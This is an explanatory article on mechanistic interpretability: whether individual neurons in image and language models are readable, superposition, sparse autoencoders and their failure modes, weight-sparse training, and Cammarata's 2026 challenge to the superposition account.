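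To find these directions, Colin and colleagues took the 300 pictures that activated a neuron most and recorded the activity of its whole layer for each one. They approximated each activation vector as a weighted sum of ten patterns, with no negative weights or entries. With two patterns, for example, (4, 2, 6) is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 2). This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation, and it is an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. Of the ten patterns, they kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 pictures.

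In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed without noticing what the pictures had in common. For example, if the nine contrasting pictures all showed monkeys and the other nine did not, a participant could succeed by avoiding the picture of a monkey. For the second and third experiments, the researchers matched the kinds of object in the two sets as closely as they could.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with fitted directions |
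|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched objects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched objects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The largest difference in correct answers, about nine percentage points, understates the difference in recognition because half of all guesses are right. If people either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 52 per cent of trials with neurons and 70 per cent with fitted directions. For VGG16, the figures are 54 and 63 per cent. People also did better with fitted directions from deeper layers, but the researchers found no such reliable trend for neurons.

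Colin and colleagues also estimated how much each network's answers depended on single neurons and on the fitted directions, because a direction can be easy to recognise but unimportant to the network. The two mattered about equally in ResNet50, and the fitted directions mattered slightly more in VGG16.

They also scored how close each fitted direction was to a single neuron. A direction with all its weight on one neuron scores 1, and one that weights every neuron equally scores 0. In a layer of four neurons, equal weight on two of them scores 0.59. The average was 0.45 in VGG16 and 0.40 in ResNet50, so the patterns in ResNet50 were more widely distributed. This affected the comparison of the two networks. People found ResNet50 significantly easier to understand than VGG16 when they saw fitted directions, but not when they saw neurons.

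The comparison was not quite even, because the 80 neurons in each network were a broad sample, whereas each fitted direction was the most prominent of ten candidates. Colin and colleagues also found that matching objects had only partly removed the flaw in the first experiment. Finally, the task tested only whether the strongest examples look alike, not whether someone could predict a neuron's activity for an ordinary picture.

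In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the most important neurons with the most important principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which activation vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In AlexNet, a few components accounted for much of the variation in activity. The components accounted for the network's function more completely than the neurons did on two measures, and people in a study judged them easier to understand.

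Principal components are at right angles to one another, so switching to them rotates the neurons' axes. A random rotation made AlexNet harder to interpret, but the rotation to principal components made its most important axes easier to interpret. Neurons in image networks therefore seem easier to interpret than arbitrary directions but harder than some that an investigator can find. However, the human studies covered only three convolutional networks, none of which processed text.

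### Writing a description for every neuron

Language models have far too many neurons for people to inspect one at a time. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 based each description on passages that strongly activated the neuron. According to EleutherAI, a research group that later developed cheaper methods, GPT-4 received these passages as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation.

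To score a description, a language model uses it to predict the neuron's activation at each token in new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the description is no help. The average in OpenAI's study was 0.151, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation in activity. OpenAI called the descriptions imperfect.

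The research organisation Transluce got much better scores the following year. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about five cents each. These neurons can have strong activations of either sign, so each got two descriptions. One neuron's positive activations were associated with the word "east" and its negative ones with the north-west coast of the United States.

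Choi and colleagues' main improvement was to generate 25 descriptions for each case and keep the best. The candidates' scores could differ widely. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They then trained a model on the highest-scoring descriptions so that it would write better ones.

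On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. Choi and colleagues had trained the scoring model on similar automated descriptions, so it may have favoured the automated ones here. With an ordinary language model as the scorer, the automated descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the scores depend partly on the scoring model.

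### How good descriptions mislead

For scoring, Choi and colleagues used only five random passages for every 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. They acknowledge that a neuron's description may not cover its more moderate activations, which can still contribute a great deal to an answer. They also saw "Bible" neurons activate on text unrelated to the Bible.

Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in 2021, which they called an interpretability illusion. In BERT, an earlier language model, the sentences that activated a neuron most in one collection of text could suggest that it stood for one simple idea, while the top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. The illusion also affected directions that combined many neurons, so the problem is with judging by top examples rather than with neurons in particular.

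A description can also be too broad. For example, "text about reinforcement learning" may fit every passage that strongly activates a neuron, even if most other text about reinforcement learning leaves it inactive. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence. They also found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal effects the descriptions implied.

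Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, tested descriptions of what neurons respond to. A language model wrote ten passages that fitted each description, and the researchers compared the neuron's activity on these with its activity on 1,000 random passages. The score is the chance that the neuron is more active for a fitting passage than for a random one, so guessing would give 0.5. Britten and colleagues used the same statistic to compare the performance of neurons and monkeys. OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.64. Another method's descriptions of Llama neurons scored 0.55, which was not reliably better than chance.

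One reason could be that a neuron needs more than one description. Kopf and colleagues sorted the passages that activated a neuron into five groups and described each group separately. One neuron that earlier researchers thought might have a single meaning responded to quantities, articles such as "the", and opinions. The best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for Llama. But picking the best of five after seeing the scores is bound to raise the score, and the average over all five was no better than that of the single descriptions.

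Sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions that researchers have fitted to avoid mixed meanings, did no better on this test. Single descriptions of these features scored 0.57 in a small version of GPT-2 and 0.58 in one of Google's Gemma models. These figures can't rank neurons against features because the models and layers were different, but they suggest that the low scores are partly due to the descriptions.

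Descriptions of this kind are also incomplete. Choi and colleagues say that theirs describe when a neuron is active, but not how the model uses it to reach a decision. For example, the inputs of the "John" neuron in the same Llama model seemed unrelated until someone looked at the word it added. Direct comparisons in language models have also given mixed results. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues judged sparse-autoencoder features much easier to understand than neurons, based on one researcher's ratings of 162 features and neurons in all. In 2026 Arora and colleagues found that the neurons of MLP blocks were as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features.

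### The same neurons in different networks

If concepts lay along arbitrary directions, there would be little reason to expect two separately trained networks to have neurons that respond alike. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) looked for such neurons by running the same text or pictures through pairs of models. Two neurons, one from each model, counted as "Rosetta Neurons" if each was the one in its model whose activations correlated most strongly with the other's. The language models had between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons.

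Larger models had more Rosetta Neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the models did:

number of Rosetta Neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta Neurons, and their share of the total falls by 60 per cent. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size.

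The Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as the models grew. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly a neuron's output vector favoured a small set of words. This preference rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most and asked whether these shared a single visual feature. As the models grew, the proportion of "yes" answers rose for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the others. Both measures are indirect, and the second again relies on the examples that activate each neuron most.

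Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as the result of limited room. In their model, a network can represent a feature cleanly, with a neuron mostly to itself, or mix it with others. Making a feature cleaner helps the network's predictions, but with diminishing returns, and the total amount of cleanness available is proportional to the number of neurons. If the importance of the feature in rank r is proportional to r^(−β), the best allocation is

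cleanness = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. Suppose β is 2 and the cutoff is 100. The tenth feature then has a cleanness of 99, the fiftieth has 3 and the hundredth has none. Doubling the cutoff to 200 takes about four times as many neurons, and raises the tenth feature to 399 and the fiftieth to 15. Features that were already clean become cleaner, a few more join them, and a growing number of rare ones stay mixed. The observed values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

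This would help explain why researchers keep finding remarkable neurons in networks where most neurons are hard to describe. Dravid and colleagues compared neurons only with other neurons, so even the Rosetta Neurons may not be the clearest directions available.

They did test how precise one Rosetta Neuron was, using its response to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several programming languages. On a scale where 1 means finding all the JavaScript and nothing else, it scored 0.98. Another neuron in the search, with no counterpart in the other model, had also responded to JavaScript in ordinary training text. It scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection, because it responded to web programming in general. Someone who had seen only a few of the passages that activated each neuron might have described both the same way.

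## Why would a network spread its concepts across neurons?

Few neurons in a language model respond to a single concept as clearly as the JavaScript neuron that Dravid and colleagues found. The usual explanation for the others is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that do this and worked out when it helps.

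### Three features in two neurons

Each of these networks receives a list of feature values, x, compresses it into a smaller number of neurons, h, and tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to store that feature. Training adjusts W and the constants b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, and errors on important features count for more.

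Suppose there are three equally important features, two neurons, and b is zero. If the features are also sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies the neurons' activity by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. Multiplying a direction by itself this way gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the other two gives −0.5. ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

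| Active features | Activity of the neurons | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are active, it recovers none of them. But if each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03 per cent of inputs.

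The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and always guess the average value for C. When each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, this gives an average squared error of about 0.0099, compared with 0.00015 for the triangle. When each feature is active half the time, the alternative's error rises to 0.25 and the triangle's to 0.56, so dropping C is better.

The ReLU matters as much as the sparseness. Without the ReLU, every input containing A would also produce readings of −0.5 for B and C, and the triangle would do worse than dropping C even when the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has neurons.

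The trained networks behaved as this calculation suggests. When features were common, the networks stored only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and often switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neat geometry is specific to the toy model, and say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

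Storing features is also easier than computing with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a code can preserve yes-or-no features without computing which pairs of them are both present. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, but that is a very simple calculation.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Both neurons in the triangle look polysemantic. If A is French text, B is legal language and C is baseball, neuron 1 responds to all three, and an activity of −0.5 could mean legal language or baseball. Neuron 2 responds to legal language and baseball with opposite signs. Rotating the triangle would change these responses, but no rotation can give each of the three features its own neuron, because there are only two.

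Superposition is a property of a whole layer, however, while polysemanticity is a property of one neuron, so finding some neurons that respond to only one feature doesn't refute superposition. The toy network could give A its own neuron and store B and C as opposite directions on the other one. The first neuron would then respond only to A, but the layer would still hold three features in two neurons.

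Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network has more features than neurons. In a layer with two neurons, two features can lie along directions such as (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have its own neuron. This is especially likely when nothing in the network's operations favours aligning features with individual neurons.

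Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron directly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with one neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, and each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though no two features ever occur together.

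Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Many of the neurons still had more than one meaning.

Other neurons respond to logical combinations of concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reproduces examples from a 2020 study by Mu and Andreas, in which some neurons in image models responded to simple combinations and others to concepts that seemed unrelated. A neuron that responds to a combination may be useful, like the conjunctive cell that solves the exclusive-or problem. Some seemingly unrelated inputs may also share something the investigator has missed, as with the "John" neuron. Cammarata has argued that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition in a similar way.

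### Sparse probing

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) looked for signs of superposition in real language models. Its method, sparse probing, trains a classifier to detect a property of the text from the activity of only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the property may have a dedicated neuron. If accuracy keeps improving as the classifier gets more neurons, the information is more spread out.

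"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on neuron activations, to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some properties seemed to have dedicated neurons, including one for French text. In the early layers, phrases such as "social security" depended on several neurons, each of which also responded to many other phrases. Superposition predicts this pattern because there are far more such phrases than neurons and each phrase is rare. But a probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it, and it can find only properties that the researchers thought to test.

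### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anyone who knew the three directions of the triangle could recover the features from the two neurons. In a real network nobody knows the directions, or even how many there are. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from the activity alone. Bricken and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record the activation vector, a, of one layer at each token.
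2. An encoder computes the strength of each feature in a dictionary, usually a much larger number of features than there are neurons: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ). Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, b and cᵢ are learned constants, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding.
3. A decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each scaled by its strength: â = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Each direction dᵢ has a length of 1.
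4. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much the penalty matters.
5. From time to time, the researchers reset features that have stopped becoming active.

The penalty leads the autoencoder to the triangle. When only feature B is active, the two neurons have activities of −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with directions along the neurons' axes could reconstruct this with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. A dictionary containing B's direction needs only one feature, with a strength of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the smaller penalty.

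Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model whose MLP block had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

A researcher rated the features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater had no idea what the typical neuron represented. These ratings come from only one tiny model.

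Learned features also correspond to rare phrases more closely than single neurons do. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested 1,500 two-word phrases. Transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Probes of the block's own neurons could detect the phrases almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But the passage that most activated each chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase, whereas for transcoder features it did in 75.6 per cent of cases.

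### Faults in the learned features

A dictionary never reconstructs a large model's activity perfectly, and the missing part can make the model's predictions worse. In 2024 OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the real activity with the reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

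The penalty itself causes some of this error. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder's estimate is f, training reduces (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Newer designs, such as gated autoencoders, reduce this shrinkage.

Bricken and colleagues also noticed feature splitting. In their dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In their dictionary of 4,096, three features responded to different kinds of base64. Both descriptions may be correct, as maps at two scales can be. But then the number of features in a network depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which makes it harder to test the claim that a network has more features than neurons.

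Feature absorption is more damaging, because it makes descriptions of features wrong. Chanin and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose that "starts with S" and "the word *short*" lie along perpendicular directions, and that both are present at a strength of 1 when the model reads *short*. Using two features adds 2 to the sum that the penalty multiplies, while a single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector and adds only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a combined feature for *short*, and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word. Someone who used the "starts with S" feature as a detector would miss the word, and could not discover the error by reading only the passages in which the feature is active.

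Researchers often count a feature as recovered if its direction is close enough to a known one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines features that pass this test but do not activate when they should, so checking directions is not enough to establish recovery.

Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and about 7,600 of these also matched a single neuron. In a dictionary of about a million, only 22,000 had a close match. The features without a match may still describe the activity usefully, but it is hard to argue that they are the network's own basic parts if a second run finds different ones.

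*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports the most awkward result for supporters. When autoencoders were trained on transformers with random weights, automated descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained transformers. This is possible because even a random network passes on information about which words are present, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

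Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their small model by giving it random weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single words, and they could make little sense of the others. In the trained model, they found features that depended on context. High description scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary shows what a network has learned, though features for more abstract properties may still be useful.

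### Are all features directions?

Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues define it, assumes that every feature is a direction. Some properties seem to need more than a single direction. The days of the week form a cycle, for example, and language models can represent them as points around a circle. An autoencoder could represent the circle with seven directions, one for each day, but its dictionary would not show that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday.

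Defenders can reply that apparent exceptions may come from looking for the wrong features. Li and colleagues trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and could not find directions for "black" and "white" on each square. Nanda and colleagues later found directions for "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent". This reply is good for Othello but too easy as a general defence, because someone can always propose a new list of features. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

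### What sparse coding can recover

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, set out the conditions under which the method should work. Their framework has three steps. Theory shows that a network trained to classify its inputs can recover the features behind them, but only as unknown mixtures. Sparse coding then separates the mixtures, and people or automated judges check whether the results make sense.

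The preprint *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) uses pictures to illustrate the idea of a mixture. Klindt and colleagues added an image model's activation vector for an elephant to its vector for a pink ball, and the result was close to the vector for a picture of both. Real photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result. Adding the pictures' pixels did not produce a similar match, so this additive structure came from the network.

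Separating a mixture is possible only if few features are active at once. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades under the name of compressed sensing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) compares it to colour: three dimensions of colour don't fit on a flat surface, but a large palette of colours that each use only two of the dimensions does. In general, if there are N possible features and at most K are active together, the number of neurons M has to satisfy, apart from a constant factor,

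M > K × ln(N/K)

With a million features and 100 active at a time, the right-hand side is about 920, so a layer of 4,096 neurons could be enough. With 1,000 active at a time, it is about 6,900, so the same layer would probably be too small.

Under this condition, a solution exists, but a sparse autoencoder may not find it. In the preprint, Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery because the encoder takes only one weighted sum per feature. They suggest this may be why dictionaries differ between runs. A more powerful encoder would do better, but Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak one. They worried that a stronger method might extract features that the language model could not use, since the model also relies on weighted sums and simple functions.

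Among other results, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* that each neuron represents one feature when there are exactly as many neurons as features, activity can't be negative, and the network uses as little activity as possible.

For example, suppose two independent features each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A neuron that follows one of them has an average squared activity of 2. A neuron that mixes them equally, scaled to have the same variance, has a mean of √2 and an average squared activity of 3. The neuron that follows one feature therefore uses less energy. Subtracting one feature from the other would use even less, but the activity would sometimes be negative, which is impossible for a spike rate. This could explain concept cells, although brains rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

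Another of their results implies that sparse coding can fail when a network has too few neurons. The threshold is the number of independent combinations of features that the network's answers depend on. With at least that many neurons, the best code is linear, and sparse coding may be able to separate the features even when they outnumber the neurons. With fewer, the best code is generally nonlinear, and no dictionary of directions can undo it. The original toy model could not have revealed this because it could only store features as weighted sums. When Zhou and Klindt trained networks on a task with eight such combinations, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones with two, four or six neurons, and both did almost perfectly with eight.

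Even when recovery is possible, learning the directions is hard. In simulations where only one feature was active at a time, unsupervised dictionary learning matched the true features with an average correlation of about 0.86. The match was clearly worse when more features were active together.

### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

Researchers can train a network to spread its concepts across fewer neurons, instead of trying to separate the concepts after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

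They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron was active for any opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

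Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the smaller circuits but showed that the search for them can mislead. Drori ran the search on a task the model had never learned, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found a circuit with only about 30 parts and more than 95 per cent accuracy. A small, readable circuit may therefore be partly a product of the search. Drori notes that this is evidence against the search method, not against sparse training.

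In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of searching for circuits. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight mattered. The rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply preserved at most 25 per cent. On new text, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had rules that passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Sparse training made the weights much more readable, but most of the non-zero weights still had no short description.

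Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they expect sparse models will never match the most capable ones. Some neurons in the sparse models' circuits were still polysemantic, especially in harder tasks.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited neuron activity instead of weights. Each MLP block in their small model had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active at each token could affect the output. A language model described 100 neurons and used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron would be active in new passages. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and 50 per cent for guessing.

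This result is much better than one would expect from Bricken and colleagues' failure with one active neuron, perhaps because the layer was so wide. But the model learned only from simple children's stories, which contain far fewer concepts than ordinary text.

The network's neurons also provide a rare chance to test sparse autoencoders against a known answer, because each block's output is a sum of eight known vectors and an autoencoder is supposed to recover the vectors in such a sum. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the right number of features and the right number of active ones. It reconstructed the output with an error of about 4 per cent, but the cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one averaged 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder reached 0.709. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a layer's activity well and still get most of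 the component vectors wrong.

Finally, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary, narrower block to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Compressing many clean neurons into fewer can therefore produce polysemantic ones in a model of real language, although in this case the researchers supplied the clean neurons.

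## Can the neurons of large language models be read after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in an essay that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that had made the idea famous. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in a trained network are readable as they are, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. The essay begins by reinterpreting the original evidence, which Cammarata had helped to collect.

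### A car signal among the dog neurons

The evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car signal seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit whose structure fits superposition.

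*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) summarises Cammarata's essay, explains how the mistake arose. Researchers had judged neurons partly by feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add fur and whiskers, even when the neuron was detecting something else. Cammarata made the algorithm follow the way real photographs activate a neuron, and looked for the images that pushed the neuron furthest in the opposite direction.

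The "dog" neurons appeared to detect symmetrical things that face the camera, including the fronts of cars, and they fed into both car and dog neurons in deeper layers. The neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars appeared to detect V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from fireboats also activated it, while balls, wheels and round faces inhibited it.

"V shape" describes the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it also covers flames and spray, which we wouldn't expect a cat-or-car neuron to respond to. But correcting two famous examples doesn't show that the things a polysemantic neuron responds to generally share a theme. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks learn superposition, but how often real networks do is still an open question.

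### Giving a network less room

Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. The model's size and training data were unchanged, so a shortage of neurons, the supposed cause of superposition, can't have been the main reason the original neurons were hard to interpret.

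Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones several neurons responded to specific kinds. Superposition instead predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

In the most extreme test, which Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still readable, but each responded to a broader range of features. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten neurons in the original network that had each detected curves at a different angle.

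This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. Curves appear in almost every photograph, and Elhage and colleagues' networks did not use superposition when features were common. Those networks represented the most important features and dropped the rest. A better test would shrink a layer whose features are rare, such as the names and phrases that a language model has to recognise.

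### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to something related to what it first detected, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an image model, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers came to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli.

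Rapeseed flowers and broccoli seem like an arbitrary pair if you look only at the trained neuron. Under superposition the pairing would be arbitrary, because the network could have combined features in many almost equally good ways. Under recursive generalisation each step has a reason, and a researcher who saved copies of the network during training can check whether the neuron's jobs appeared in the expected order. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever such checks have been possible. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), which looks for groups of neurons that perform a task together, cites the idea as a reason to study neurons directly.

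The order check matters because people can connect almost any two things after the fact. Yellow, roundness and fields are enough to link flowers to dogs, and a different chain could probably have linked flowers to cars. Even a correct history doesn't make the neuron easy to use, because someone relying on it to detect rapeseed flowers would still get a false alarm from broccoli.

### How many neurons have one job?

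Gated neurons can have strong activations of either sign, so Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, about 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent or so had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain about 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definition of success have all changed since then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

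The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron activates most strongly on passages about the *Titanic*, and more weakly on stories of other voyages and passages about steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting only the strongest activations would give this neuron one job, while including the weaker ones might give it three. Cammarata thinks a lower threshold mainly adds related jobs. In a few small samples examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

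A faulty tool can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool analysed only the preceding text, so it did not show that the neuron was helping to predict the next word.

Some researchers were not persuaded. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible, because someone can know that a neuron represents "the *Titanic*" without knowing how a model combines that neuron with a million others to write an answer.

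### Removing the weakest activations

Goodfire published a more technical companion study on 10 November 2026, in which Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first asked how many activations the model needs. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.00, for example, would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

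This answers the worry that Cammarata's thresholds discard too much information. If the model stored much of its information in faint patterns across thousands of neurons, removing those patterns should have done far more damage. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so ignoring the middle range loses less than one might expect.

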